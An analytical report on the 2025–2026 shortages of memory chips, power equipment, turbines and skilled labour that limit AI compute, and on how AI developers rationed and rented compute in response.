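Some DRAM prices rose by more than 600% in 2025, according to CNAS, and prices for flash memory, which stores data long-term, rose by more than 300%. Counterpoint found that the price of a 64 GB server module then rose by another 150% in a single quarter of early 2026. The contract price of one common DRAM chip rose 5.5-fold in eleven months, from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026, according to *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad* (Herbst, 2026). Semafor's *Major PC makers turn to China's CXMT amid memory shortage* (2026) reported a much smaller increase in August, with DRAM costs tripling over 18 months. The figures probably differ because they cover different mixes of products and contracts.

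Price rises have since slowed. TrendForce forecast on 30 September that contract prices for conventional DRAM would rise 10–15% in the fourth quarter, according to *Memory squeeze set to tighten through 2028, Micron says* (Swain, 2026). A year at that pace would still raise prices by 46–75%.

HBM now accounts for most of the cost of an accelerator's components. Epoch AI estimates that the four big designers' spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and that HBM made up about $20 billion of the increase. HBM's share of component cost rose from roughly half at the start of 2024 to about two-thirds at the end of 2025. These shares are uncertain because they too are based on inferred chip counts. If two-thirds is right, doubling HBM prices would raise the cost of an accelerator's components by about 67%.

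Lead times for ordinary server memory used to average 8 to 12 weeks. By March 2026 they had grown to between 20 and more than 40 weeks, according to ITWeb's *Global memory shortage is stretching server lead times* (2026), and sellers would hold a quoted price for only 24 hours. Ellis's *The global memory shortage* also gives more than 40 weeks for standard DRAM. Both sources have a commercial interest, since ITWeb's figures come from a distributor of alternative memory modules and Ellis works for a company that maintains old hardware, but the direction of the change fits the price data. If a buyer's needs double every year and it orders only enough for today, its needs at delivery will be 1.2 times the order after a 12-week wait and 1.7 times the order after a 40-week wait.

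Buyers wait longer for HBM because producers allocate it a year at a time. Micron had allocated all its 2026 supply before the end of 2025. SK Hynix had settled its 2027 volumes and prices by late October 2026, according to *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"* (권 and 박, 2026). A new buyer who asks for HBM in November 2026 may therefore have to wait until 2028, even though making the stacks takes only months.

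### Why supply responds slowly

The three makers of HBM are also the three largest makers of DRAM. SK Hynix and Samsung together had 83% of the HBM market and 63% of the DRAM market in the second quarter of 2026, according to Gray in *Korea’s Stock Market Crashed $1 Trillion*. Micron had most of the rest.

There were more than 20 significant memory producers in the 1990s. CNAS attributes the decline since then to repeated cycles in which high prices led producers to build new fabs, the fabs opened at the same time, and prices collapsed. Many companies went bankrupt, and the survivors became wary of demand spikes.

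When chips ran short during the pandemic in 2021, customers placed the same order with several suppliers, planning to keep whichever arrived first. Chipmakers mistook the duplicates for real demand, expanded, and were left with excess capacity. TechInsights' *DRAM Super-Cycle?* reports that there were 31 weeks of memory inventory by the first quarter of 2023. Memory makers were losing money and cut their investment in 2023 and 2024.

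Those cuts came just before AI demand for memory took off, and new fabs take years to make up for them. As at TSMC, building the clean room is the slow part. On the call that Swain covered, Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, said a new fab's output becomes meaningful only a few quarters after it makes its first chips.

Producers could once raise output quickly, without many new buildings, because each new manufacturing process packed more bits onto a wafer. Those gains have slowed sharply over the past decade. SemiAnalysis argues that DRAM prices now depend more on how much capacity producers add than on technology making each bit cheaper. Micron said on its June call, according to a copy published by Moomoo, that slower gains were increasing its need for new fabs and that the industry was moving clean-room space from flash memory to DRAM.

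Some new memory capacity is due by the end of 2027. SK Hynix's M15X plant in Cheongju should reach full output at the end of 2026, and the first fab at its new Yongin site starts up in 2027. Micron's two Idaho fabs will not open before 2027, according to CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*. Root.cz reports that another SK Hynix plant, a $13 billion project, will not start until 2030.

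### Was the caution reasonable?

Operations research has a simple way to think about this, the newsvendor rule. A producer that builds too little loses the profit on sales it could have made. One that builds too much loses the cost of idle capacity. The rule is to build until the probability of having too much equals

cost of too little / (cost of too little + cost of too much)

Suppose a producer expects an operating margin of 80%. Each $100 of missed sales costs it $80 in profit, and each $100 of unsold output costs it roughly $20. It should build enough to meet demand in 80% of the futures it considers plausible. At a 20% margin, it should meet demand in only 20% of them. (Idle lines use less power and material than busy ones, so this somewhat overstates the cost of building too much.)

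In 2023, when producers were losing money, the rule would have favoured building nothing unless they expected a strong recovery. That year's cuts were a sensible response to a glut.

Holding back in 2024 is harder to defend, since inventories had returned to normal and spending on AI chips was already surging. Still, the return on a new fab depends on the margin the producer earns once it opens, and nobody in 2024 was forecasting the 80% margin that SK Hynix (2026) reported for the third quarter of 2026, when its operating profit was 83.3 trillion won.

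The rule also leaves out the effect of a producer's own output on prices, which matters when there are only three producers. If a company with a third of the market raises its output by 10%, market supply rises by 3.3%. If each extra 1% of supply lowers the price by 3%, the price falls by 10%. The company's revenue is then 1.10 × 0.90 = 0.99 of its earlier level, so it has paid for a fab and earns slightly less. The price response here is invented, but buyers who badly need memory do bid hard for small amounts of it. Producers can therefore have good reason to limit their output, even though this makes memory more expensive for buyers.

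Overcapacity remains a real danger. Willy Shih of Harvard Business School told Fortune (2026) in May that memory booms have ended the same way for 60 years, and that this one is the "same cycle, except bigger amplitude". He expects the new fabs to reach volume production in late 2027 or 2028. *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (Wang, 2026) reported similar doubts among investors in July. SK Hynix shares fell 38% and Samsung shares fell 29% between 22 June and 16 July. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026), a September analysis for CSIS, discusses the risk of future overcapacity as well as the present shortages.

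China could add to a glut. CXMT, its largest DRAM maker, had 9.5% of world DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026. CXMT runs three fabs with a capacity of about 100,000 wafers a month each, and its planned fabs could raise its total above 600,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026). No Chinese company yet makes HBM in volume, so there could be a glut of ordinary DRAM while HBM stays scarce.

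To limit the risk while still growing, SK Hynix plans to build the shells of new fabs early, open their clean rooms in stages, and install tools only as demand appears. An empty shell costs far less than an equipped fab, and having one ready shortens the wait for new capacity if orders keep coming.

### Long-term contracts

Producers are also passing some of the risk to customers. By June 2026, Micron had signed 16 five-year agreements running from 2026 to 2030, according to Fortune (2026). These are take-or-pay contracts, so the customer pays for the agreed volume whether or not it takes delivery. The customers include four of the largest cloud companies and nine smaller suppliers to carmakers. By the start of October, Micron had committed more than 75% of its 2027 output.

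SK Hynix's contracts cover more than half of its planned capacity for 2027 and 2028. It has signed 14 major customers, up from 10 a quarter earlier, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026). Most of the contracts run for five years. They set a price range instead of a fixed price and require deposits.

SK Hynix also describes its DRAM and HBM as "effectively sold out" through 2029, but that includes volumes still under negotiation, which it considers highly likely to become orders. It said customers were asking for more than twice what it could supply. Some of those requests could be duplicates, since a buyer can ask all three producers for the same memory. The signed volumes are better evidence of demand than the requests, because deposits and take-or-pay terms make it expensive to sign for the same memory twice.

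Producers may loosen even signed contracts in a slump. The largest cloud companies appear among the customers of both Micron and SK Hynix, so if AI spending fell, many buyers would want to renegotiate at once, and a producer hoping for their future business might agree. Buyers with contracts can also run short of memory. Gerry Chen, chief executive of Team Group, a Taiwanese memory-module maker, said in November that his suppliers were not delivering enough under contract. He was buying the rest on the open market for 30–50% more.

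Epoch AI notes reports that large buyers have gone beyond contracts and offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines, including the lithography machines. But SK Hynix held 114.5 trillion won in cash at the end of September and plans to return about 100 trillion won to shareholders for 2026. Construction time and the company's own caution now limit its expansion, rather than a lack of money.

### When the shortage might end

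Forecasts of when the shortage will ease have moved later during 2026. In March, Counterpoint did not expect meaningful new volumes before the second half of 2027. In May, Goldman Sachs forecast that the shortage would last into 2028, according to Báo Mới's *Khan hiếm chip nhớ nghiêm trọng tại Mỹ*. By October, Michael Dell was warning that it could last until 2030, according to TechRadar's *Analysts forecast Chinese RAM surge through 2028*.

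| Forecaster | Date (2026) | Forecast | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willy Shih | May | new fabs in late 2027 or 2028, then a crash | academic, with no evident stake |
| Micron | by 1 October | 2027 and 2028 tighter than 2026; no date for balance | selling contracts for 2028 |
| Michael Dell | October | could last until 2030 | buys memory and sells computers, so gains if customers order early |
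| SK Hynix | 27 October | shortage through 2030 | selling contracts of five years or more |
| Team Group | 2 November | balance in the second half of 2028 at the earliest | earning record profits from high prices |

Almost everyone in the table gains if customers believe the shortage will last, because a buyer who expects scarcity until 2030 will sign a longer contract at a higher price. But the producers are also investing based on their forecasts. SK Hynix plans to spend significantly more on capacity in 2027 than in 2026, and would lose money on that investment if its forecast were wrong.

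SK Hynix's forecast also depends on AI demand. The company expects the market for AI data-centre infrastructure to grow by 40% a year to 2030. If it grew by 20% a year instead, the market in 2030 would be (1.2/1.4)^4, or 54%, of the expected size. A shortfall that large could turn the shortage into a glut even if no extra fabs were built.

Independent estimates of the gap are not much help. Maruccia's *Chipmakers on track to meet only 60% of AI memory demand* cites a Nikkei Asia report that supply will meet only about 60% of HBM demand by the end of 2027. According to the report, output is growing by 7.5% a year, and 12% would close the gap. These figures cannot all describe the same thing, because two years of growth at 12% instead of 7.5% would leave output only about 9% higher, raising supply from 60% of demand to 65%. The growth rates may refer to wafers across the whole industry and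 the 60% to HBM alone.

I put more weight on the construction dates than on any of the forecasts. Little new capacity can reach full output before 2028, so an earlier end to the shortage would probably require weaker demand.

### Who goes short

CSIS cites estimates that data centres will take 50% to 70% of all memory chips made in 2026. If their demand doubled every year and supply stayed flat, they would need the entire output within six to twelve months, and other buyers would have to buy less.

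Makers of phones and computers have raised prices, cut specifications or sold fewer units. Sony raised the price of the PlayStation 5 by up to $150 in March, and entry-level 5G phones in India cost about 30% more in May than in the previous October. The research firm IDC expects smartphone shipments to fall by 16.7% in 2026. Cheap devices are affected most, because memory makes up a larger share of their cost and their buyers are less able to pay extra.

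Carmakers need less memory but have trouble switching suppliers, because they must test and approve each part for use in vehicles. Telecoms companies face higher costs for network equipment. In June, a coalition of trade associations for these industries, retailers and makers of medical devices asked the US government to act, according to CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem*. The three producers oppose intervention, arguing that it would distort the market.

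Acer, Asus and HP have begun using limited numbers of CXMT's chips in notebooks, and Apple has lobbied for permission to use Chinese memory. CXMT is on a Pentagon list of companies with links to China's military, which makes American buyers wary. TechRadar expects most of CXMT's extra output to stay in China anyway.

Large AI buyers are only partly protected from the shortage. CNAS reports that Meta is running some older data centres for longer because it cannot get new servers fast enough. Cloud companies and server makers have switched some machines from 96 or 128 GB memory modules to 32 or 64 GB ones. According to *AI server makers hike prices up to 45%* (Ferreira, 2026), buyers of AI servers have also faced price rises of up to 45% months after signing their contracts.

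Small firms, universities and some governments can neither absorb such increases nor offer a supplier five years of guaranteed orders. CSIS expects them to pay more and get less compute. Independent groups that test AI models are in a similar position unless a developer or a government lends them compute. Báo Mới reports that since June many small businesses have been almost unable to buy memory.

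## Power equipment, network parts and skilled trades for data centres

A developer that has secured its logic, packaging and memory still needs a data centre with enough power to run the chips. Much of the electrical equipment for a large site now takes longer to arrive than the building takes to construct. The slowest item is a new transmission line, which can take longer to build than a chip fab.

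### Connecting to the grid

If a nearby high-voltage line has spare capacity, a utility can connect a data centre that needs a few hundred megawatts through a new substation. If not, someone has to build a line, which the International Energy Agency (IEA) said in 2025 could take four to eight years in advanced economies. Dominion Energy, which serves the world's largest cluster of data centres, in northern Virginia, warned in 2024 that big new sites there could wait up to seven years for a connection. The IEA estimated that grid constraints could delay about 20% of the data-centre capacity planned worldwide for construction by 2030.

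Data centres need power stations as well as grid connections. The US grid reliability body NERC expects PJM, the grid operator for 13 states in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, to be at high risk of a capacity shortfall by 2029, according to CSIS's *Energy Infrastructure and the Defense Industrial Base*.

The substation's main component is a power transformer, which lowers the voltage from long-distance lines to a level the site can use. Buyers waited about 50 weeks for a transformer in 2021 and 120 in 2024, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market*. In the second quarter of 2025, the average wait was 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 for the transformers that connect power stations to the grid, according to Wood Mackenzie figures reported in POWER Magazine.

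Figures from 2026 vary more. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter's summary of the IEA's 2026 report, gives transformer waits of two to three years. pv magazine (2026) cites PwC analysts who put waits for high-capacity units at up to four years, and Chen, in *Industry Opportunities In Global Power Grid Construction*, says waits in the United States, Europe and China often exceed three to four years. These sources cover different transformer sizes, so they don't show that the average wait has risen since 2025.

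American factories cannot meet US demand for power transformers. Wood Mackenzie expected imports to make up about 80% of US supply in 2025, and estimated a 30% shortfall even with those imports. In August 2026 the White House declared a national emergency over the risks of foreign-made equipment on the grid. If that leads to import limits, buyers will lose part of their main source of supply.

A transformer maker that expands its plant can still run short of parts. Bushings, the insulated fittings that carry current through a transformer's casing, have two-year lead times, according to an interview with the head of the bushing maker Trench Group (Patel, 2026, *Can U.S. High-Voltage Grid Equipment Supply Keep Pace With 765-kV Expansion*). In October the turbine maker GE Vernova agreed to buy Trench for $9 billion. Only one American company produces the steel for transformer cores.

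The site also needs switchgear, the breakers and switches that control the current and cut it off when something fails. In July, CoBank, a lender to rural utilities, reviewed the supply of transformers, switchgear and other grid equipment. It found that items once available in under a year had in some cases taken three or four years, according to the National Law Review's *The Grid's Bottleneck Isn't Just Money. It's Materials*.

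Data centres' demand for electrical equipment is still rising. *Data center purchases of electrical equipment up 80% since 2025* (Penrod, 2026) takes its 80% figure from the October earnings call of Hubbell, an American supplier. Wood Mackenzie thinks the US market for this equipment could grow from $20 billion to $65 billion by 2030, according to *Data centers to triple US power equipment market to $65B* (Marshall, 2026).

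### Gas turbines and on-site power

Some developers try to avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating their own electricity, usually from gas. But the wait for large gas turbines is longer than for transformers. It averaged about two years in 2021 and almost five by 2025, according to Wood Mackenzie figures in The Vanguard USA's *Oak Ridge report puts gas turbine waits past five years*. The US Department of Energy puts the longest waits at seven years.

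Manufacturers also report long queues for gas turbines. A Mitsubishi Power executive told S&P Global in June that deliveries took five years and that order books were full through 2030. GE Vernova had a backlog of 116 gigawatts (GW) in July and was taking reservations for 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). By late October it expected to end the year with at least 130 GW under contract (finanzen.at, 2026, *KI-Boom beflügelt GE Vernova*).

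In March, Bobby Noble, who manages turbine research at the non-profit Electric Power Research Institute, put lead times at more than five years for large turbines and 18 to 36 months for smaller ones. His figures are similar to those from sellers, who benefit when customers fear a long queue. Worldwide orders rose from 58 GW in 2024 to 100 GW in 2025, and average prices rose from about $2,000 to $3,000 per kilowatt in six months.

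Turbine makers face the same dilemma as memory makers. They expanded during the dot-com boom and had excess capacity when it ended. Noble thinks demand is broader this time because factories, electrification and the retirement of old power stations are driving orders, as well as data centres. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries plans to double its capacity through 2028, according to Electrical Contractor's *Meeting the Moment*. Wood Mackenzie expects lead times to start falling by 2027 as new factories increase production.

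A site that relies on its own turbines needs spare ones to cover repairs and peaks in load. In April 2026 the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* put the extra capacity at 30% to 70% of demand. At Noble's price, turbines for a 1 GW site would therefore cost $3.9–5.1 billion instead of $3 billion. Given the queue for turbines, the IEA doubts that on-site gas is reliably faster than a grid connection for large data centres. Developers have proposed 70 GW of on-site power, but had only 5.6 GW under construction when *The IEA Weighs in* appeared.

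On-site power uses many of the same scarce parts as grid power, according to RAND's *Supply Chain Vulnerabilities May Worsen Critical Electrical Equipment Bottlenecks*, published in November 2026. A developer that leaves the grid may avoid a fight over permits for a new line but still have to wait for the same switchboards and cables.

### Which item sets the opening date

| Item | Lead time | Source and date |
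|---|---|---|
| New transmission line | 4–8 years | IEA, 2025 |
| Large gas turbine | over 5 years | Noble, March 2026 |
| Smaller gas turbine | 18–36 months | Noble, March 2026 |
| Power transformer | 2–3 years | *The IEA Weighs in*, 2026 |
| Switchgear and other grid equipment | 3–4 years in some cases | CoBank, July 2026 |
| Transformer bushings | 2 years | Trench Group, September 2026 |

Constructing the data-centre building takes about two years, according to *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). Most of these waits can run in parallel, so the opening date depends on the longest one and on the time needed for installation and testing afterwards.

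Suppose the grid has spare capacity, the building takes 104 weeks to construct and the transformer takes 128 weeks to arrive. If the developer orders the transformer on the day construction starts, the finished building will wait 24 weeks for it. If the developer starts construction but waits a year for a customer to sign before ordering the transformer, the building will stand idle for 76 weeks. If the site also needs a new power line that takes six years, neither choice affects the opening date.

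Because lead times are long, developers increasingly order power equipment before they have a customer. Chevron ordered seven large turbines from GE Vernova about two years before it signed a 20-year agreement to supply Microsoft with electricity from them. Ordering early moves the risk of a cancelled project from the customer to the developer.

Cooling goes in once the building is up. The IEA says one rack of AI servers can give off as much heat as 30 gas boilers, so the pipes and pumps have to be ready before the servers can run at full power.

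Optical links, which carry data between racks as light, are harder to obtain at short notice because only a few specialised suppliers make their lasers. In December 2025 TrendForce reported that Nvidia had reserved so much of the supply of one common type of laser that lead times stretched beyond 2027. A new buyer then faced a wait of at least two years, not much shorter than the wait for a transformer.

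Accelerators usually arrive last. A developer with a place in the queue can schedule the delivery for when the power comes on, but has to reserve the memory a year or more ahead.

### How xAI opened Colossus in 122 days

In September 2024 Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, switched on Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia accelerators in Memphis, Tennessee. The company said it had built the site in 122 days. It saved most of the construction time by moving into a disused Electrolux appliance factory.

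The factory's grid connection supplied only about 8 megawatts (MW), and a cluster that size needs more than 100, so xAI ran trailer-mounted gas turbines next to the building. It also installed Tesla batteries to smooth the load, which at AI data centres can swing by more than half of rated capacity within a second. A new substation raised the grid supply to 150 MW in May 2025, eight months after the cluster opened.

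Those eight months were valuable because a cluster that opens eight months late starts with a much smaller share of the industry's compute. If that compute grows 2.5-fold a year, it grows 1.8-fold in eight months.

Residents were exposed to pollution from the turbines. xAI ran them without air-pollution permits, and the county health department treated them as temporary equipment, exempt for up to 364 days. In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, photographed 35 turbines at the site with a combined capacity of 421 MW. It estimated that they could emit 1,200 to 2,000 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides a year. In June it gave notice that it would sue under the Clean Air Act on behalf of the NAACP, a civil-rights organisation. The county issued a permit for 15 turbines in July.

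Copying this approach would be harder in 2026. Few empty factories have the space and a usable grid connection nearby, and a buyer of new small turbines now waits 18 to 36 months. A developer could still rent used turbines, but would compete with others who want power before the grid can provide it.

### Electricians, line workers and technicians

Installing this equipment requires skilled workers. American electricians usually serve an apprenticeship of four to five years, and line workers, who build and repair power lines, train for about three to four years. Many fab technicians take a two-year college course, although some start after a few weeks of training. Someone who starts an electrician's apprenticeship now will qualify in 2030 or 2031, about when a large gas turbine ordered today starts running.

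Apprentices do useful work while they train, but they need qualified people to supervise them, which limits how many can start at once. A developer in a hurry can pay more to hire electricians away from other projects, much as AI companies outbid phone makers for wafers, but this slows those other projects. The IEA presentation *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026) found that 19 of the 21 large AI data centres under construction in the United States were within 65 km of a city of at least 100,000 people. Building near cities gives developers more workers to hire, but also more competition for them.

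Good measurements of the shortage are scarce. In 2023 the Semiconductor Industry Association and Oxford Economics forecast that the US chip industry would add about 115,000 jobs by 2030 and fail to fill 67,000 of them, including 26,400 technician jobs. They assumed that students would keep completing degrees at the same rate, and the association was lobbying for public money to train more people.

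TSMC's experience in Arizona is more direct evidence. In 2023 it postponed production at its first fab there from 2024 to 2025 because it could not find enough workers skilled enough to install the equipment, and it sent technicians from Taiwan to help. Its second Arizona fab is slightly ahead of schedule, which suggests that a local workforce can learn, though much of that learning took place on the delayed first project.

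Noble says turbine makers also need more skilled manufacturing workers, and building power stations requires more engineers and construction workers. The Oak Ridge report, based on an industry workshop in spring 2026, lists long-term shortages in precision casting, coatings and repair engineering. Many turbines installed around 2000 are now due for major overhauls, which take up the same workers and suppliers as building new turbines. Noble warns that bringing in inexperienced suppliers too quickly could also shorten the life of the parts.

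### Power or chips?

Power was the most common limit on AI companies' growth in 2024 and 2025, according to CNAS, but by 2026 it was chips. TSMC's C.C. Wei said in January that his customers had told him to solve the silicon shortage first and not to worry about anything else. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in February that the bottleneck shifts back and forth and that it was chips again. In March his colleague Brad Lightcap said it was memory.

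Others have blamed power. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2025 that the company had chips it could not plug in because it lacked finished buildings with electricity. DIGITIMES still named power as the main constraint in June 2026.

CNAS reports that an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2023, cost more to rent in spring 2026 than it had several years earlier. A shortage of either chips or power would raise that price, because a rented chip comes with a building and electricity. Unused stock is better evidence of which is short. Finished accelerators pile up in warehouses when power is short, as Nadella described, and powered halls stand empty when chips are short.

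Both can happen at once because firms made different purchases years ago. In this invented example, each firm can run only as much as the smaller of its two supplies allows.

| | Power (MW) | Chips (MW they would draw) | Running (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 500 | 300 | 300 |
| Firm B | 200 | 400 | 200 |
| Together | 700 | 700 | 500 |

Firm A is short of chips and Firm B is short of power, though together they have enough of both. They could run all 700 MW if B could put its spare chips in A's empty halls, but the halls may have the wrong cooling, or A may want to keep the space for chips it has already ordered. Industry totals can therefore indicate one shortage while a particular firm faces the other.

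CNAS expects chips to limit the growth of AI compute for at least the next year. The power available in that period depends mostly on equipment that developers ordered in 2023 and 2024, while large turbines ordered now will mainly affect the power available in 2031. Chips could therefore be the limit in 2027, and power could be the limit again a few years later.

The IEA's forecast gives some reason to expect this. The agency expects AI-focused data centres to use three times as much electricity in 2030 as in 2025, an increase of about 25% a year. For compute to keep growing 2.5-fold a year on that supply, the computing done per unit of electricity would have to double every year. If efficiency improves more slowly, either the forecast is too low or electricity will slow the growth of compute.

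Underestimating future power supply can also cause a chip shortage. CNAS points out that a firm expecting too little power will order fewer chips, which gives chipmakers less reason to expand. Suppose a firm wants 1,000 MW of compute in 2029 but expects power for only 600 MW and orders chips to match. If the grid connection then supplies 900 MW, the firm will have chips for only two-thirds of it. It will then report a chip shortage caused by its own power forecast.

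Delayed projects could have a similar effect. In April, Bloomberg found that developers would probably delay or cancel a third to a half of the US data centres planned for 2026, and Electrical Contractor names the turbine shortage as a leading cause. Because TSMC checks on its customers' data centres, a firm whose site is late may also lose wafers.

A firm unsure of its future power supply has reason to order too much electrical equipment rather than too little. The average large transformer on the US grid is more than 40 years old, so one that arrives early will still be useful when the site is ready, whereas accelerators lose value every month they sit in a warehouse waiting for power.

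## How AI developers coped with too few chips in 2026

AI developers could not get enough new chips in 2026, so they rationed customers' access, kept old hardware running and rented whatever compute they could find. They also signed contracts for compute that will arrive over several years. Developers lost sales because of the shortage, but it is much harder to tell whether it slowed AI progress.

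### Rationing customers

Anthropic had the most visible trouble. Its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the four months to April 2026, according to CNAS. At the tenfold annual growth Amodei had described in February, it would have reached only about $19 billion, and he had deliberately bought less compute than even that growth would have required.

Subscribers to Anthropic's Claude models have one usage allowance for each five-hour session and another for the week. On 26 March, Anthropic engineer Thariq Shihipar wrote on X that session allowances would run out faster between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time on weekdays. Weekly allowances stayed the same. TechRadar's *Claude serre la vis sur son utilisation aux heures de pointe* (2026) notes that the company made no official announcement. Shihipar expected about 7% of users to hit a limit they would previously have avoided,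 and Geeky Gadgets' *Anthropic Quietly Tightens Claude’s Peak-Hour Session Usage Limits* quotes his advice to run heavy background jobs at quieter times. To encourage off-peak use, Anthropic had also doubled allowances outside peak hours that month, until 28 March, according to PYMNTS's *AI Usage Limits Are Becoming the New Reality for Consumers*.

Moving demand to quieter hours helps because nobody can store unused accelerator hours. Suppose a developer can serve 100 requests a second, and customers send 120 during the day and 60 at night. The developer turns away 20 requests a second during the day but has capacity for 40 more at night. If daytime users move a sixth of their requests to the night, the developer can serve everyone without another chip. This stops working once demand at night also reaches capacity.

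Other limits were more direct. PYMNTS reports that Google and Anthropic replaced vague wording about access with published caps, and that Anthropic blocked outside software disguised as Anthropic's app to exploit flat-rate subscriptions. OpenAI's Altman had already said in November 2025 that a lack of compute was forcing the company to limit usage and hold back new features and models.

### Research, training or customers

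A developer that is short of compute but won't turn customers away can raise prices, cut research, train smaller models or offer a worse product, according to CNAS. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of this choice in April, "The most intense internal conversations we have are about that allocation."

Research is the largest source of compute that developers can divert to other uses. It accounts for most of AI companies' compute spending, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by independent experts chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. For example, a hypothetical developer has 100 units of compute and uses 60 for research and training and 40 for customers. A year later it has 150 units. If customers' needs have doubled to 80, research and training get 70, a rise of only 17% although total compute grew by half. If customers' needs have tripled to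 120, research and training fall to 30.

The public evidence probably understates how much of the shortage fell on research, because outsiders can see usage limits immediately but can't see cancelled experiments.

### Old servers and rising rents

Meta was keeping some older data centres running because new servers were scarce. Keeping old accelerators running adds little compute across the industry. If the compute sold each year is 2.5 times the previous year's, chips more than three years old make up only about 6% of all the compute ever sold. Keeping old machines helps more with ordinary servers, because their numbers grow more slowly.

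Renting was the other way to get chips quickly. In March, Chiam and colleagues asked every specialist rental company they knew for a small cluster and found that other customers had already taken everything. Rents normally fall as a chip ages, but rents for Nvidia's 2023 H100 were rising.

The size of the increase in rental prices depends on the measure used. 정 (2026) reported in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* that the H100 cost $3.28 an hour on 7 September on Ornn, a trading platform for AI compute, up 22% in a month. The newer H200 cost $4.56 and the B200 $6.75. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) found that advertised H100 prices were 29% higher than transaction prices.

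| Date in 2026 | H100 rent per hour | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Early August | $2.69 | Ornn |
| 7 September | $3.28 | Ornn |
| Mid-October | $2.74 | index of transactions |
| 12–18 October | $3.53 | median of 36 advertised prices |

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, used Ornn's data to compare chip rents in October with those in January. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that rents had risen 35% for the H100, 160% for the H200 and 120% for the B200. The Russian site iXBT, in *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), cites the same source but gives increases of 54%, 143% and 111%, along with 9% for the older A100. Asianet Newsable also says that rents were 9% to 143% above where six years of steady depreciation would have put them. iXBT's increases span the same range, so one of the outlets may have confused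 the two measures.

The sources also disagree about how rents moved at the start of the year. iXBT reports that H100 and B200 rents fell as much as 23% below their January level in the first quarter. But Chiam and colleagues saw prices rising in March, and an index from the data firm Silicon Data, cited by CNAS, shows the B200 rising from about $4.40 in January to $5.04 in mid-March. Rental contracts differ in length and in how firmly they guarantee a machine, so separate indices can move in opposite directions for a while. The sources all agree that by autumn old chips had held their value far better than usual. Rents by then did not support the investor Michael Burry's 2025 argument that big technology companies were inflating their profits by assuming AI chips would stay useful for too long.

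### Advance contracts and signs of surplus

Developers responded to the shortage by committing to far more compute. By September, Anthropic had advance commitments of $517 billion and OpenAI $750 billion, according to the newsletter writer Michael Parekh in *Anthropic's $517B vs OpenAI's $750B Compute Race* (2026). He took the Anthropic figure from The Information. In August, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that OpenAI would build 12 GW of computing infrastructure by 2030. The total is a large change for Anthropic, which was cautious in February.

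Several suppliers may be counting on the same money. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers’ inflated expectations* reports Altman's warning that chipmakers were each planning on huge orders from OpenAI, Anthropic and a few others, whose combined purchases might not justify all the expansion. TSMC's C.C. Wei had made much the same point about his customers in July. As a buyer, Altman would benefit if suppliers lowered their expectations and prices, but he also knows what OpenAI intends to order.

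There was also growing concern about whether enough capital existed to fund everyone's plans, according to a November article, *The AI boom is facing another supply crunch* (Ma, 2026). CoreWeave, which rents out accelerators, paid $846 million in interest in the third quarter. Credit was still available, though. Elon Musk said in October that SpaceX had secured $40 billion of debt to buy chips and expand its data centres.

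By the end of November some rented compute was coming back onto the market. Parekh (2026) wrote in *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* that Anthropic was handing back chips and that SpaceX had cut its rents for Blackwell chips by nearly 30%. He added that new curbs on Chinese companies' use of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia could free more capacity for American developers. Brokers suggested in The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* that some start-ups had signed up for more servers than they needed.

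This evidence is limited and does not show that the chip shortage had ended. AMD was still reporting more demand than it could supply. A start-up can have more leased servers than it needs while a larger developer waits for the newest chips, and a developer whose own data centres are opening may drop its most expensive rentals. Still, nobody had small clusters to spare in March, so conditions had changed since then.

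### Two views of the chip limit

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* and CNAS seem to disagree about how much chips limit AI. The report finds that the compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year and could keep growing at that rate until around 2030 without a fundamental bottleneck in chip manufacturing or energy. In May, CNAS said chip production was already a binding constraint.

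Much of the conflict arises because the two sources measure different things. CNAS assesses whether American companies can now buy all the compute they want for research, training and customers. The safety report assesses only whether anything would make the largest training run impossible by 2030. That run can grow faster than total compute by taking a bigger share of it. If the largest run grows fivefold a year and total compute grows 2.5-fold, the run's share doubles every year. It would need all the compute after 6.6 years if it started at 1% of the total, or after 3.3 years if it started at 10%. These starting shares are invented, but they show that training runs could keep growing to 2030 even if every developer is short of chips, with customers and smaller experiments getting the remaining compute.

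The safety report also mentions more modest forecasts, in which training compute could grow 125-fold by 2030 without hitting hard limits in energy, chips or data. Five years of fivefold annual growth would be about 3,000-fold. Growing 125-fold over five years means growing 2.6-fold a year, almost the same as the recent growth in compute sold. At that pace, the largest training runs would hardly need a bigger share of compute.

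Neither source settles the matter. The safety report lists chip manufacturing among the constraints on which evidence is limited. It also warns that companies may cut back if their investments don't bring in revenue, which would slow training even if chips were plentiful. CNAS relies heavily on statements by executives, who have reasons to overstate demand, although the rental prices give its account some independent support.

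### The cost of expanding quickly

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a mathematical model of how investment in AI feeds into automation and economic growth. In the model, compute bought slowly costs the normal price, but buying it faster costs more. The extra cost rises steeply with speed because chips, fabs and specialised machines are hard to produce quickly.

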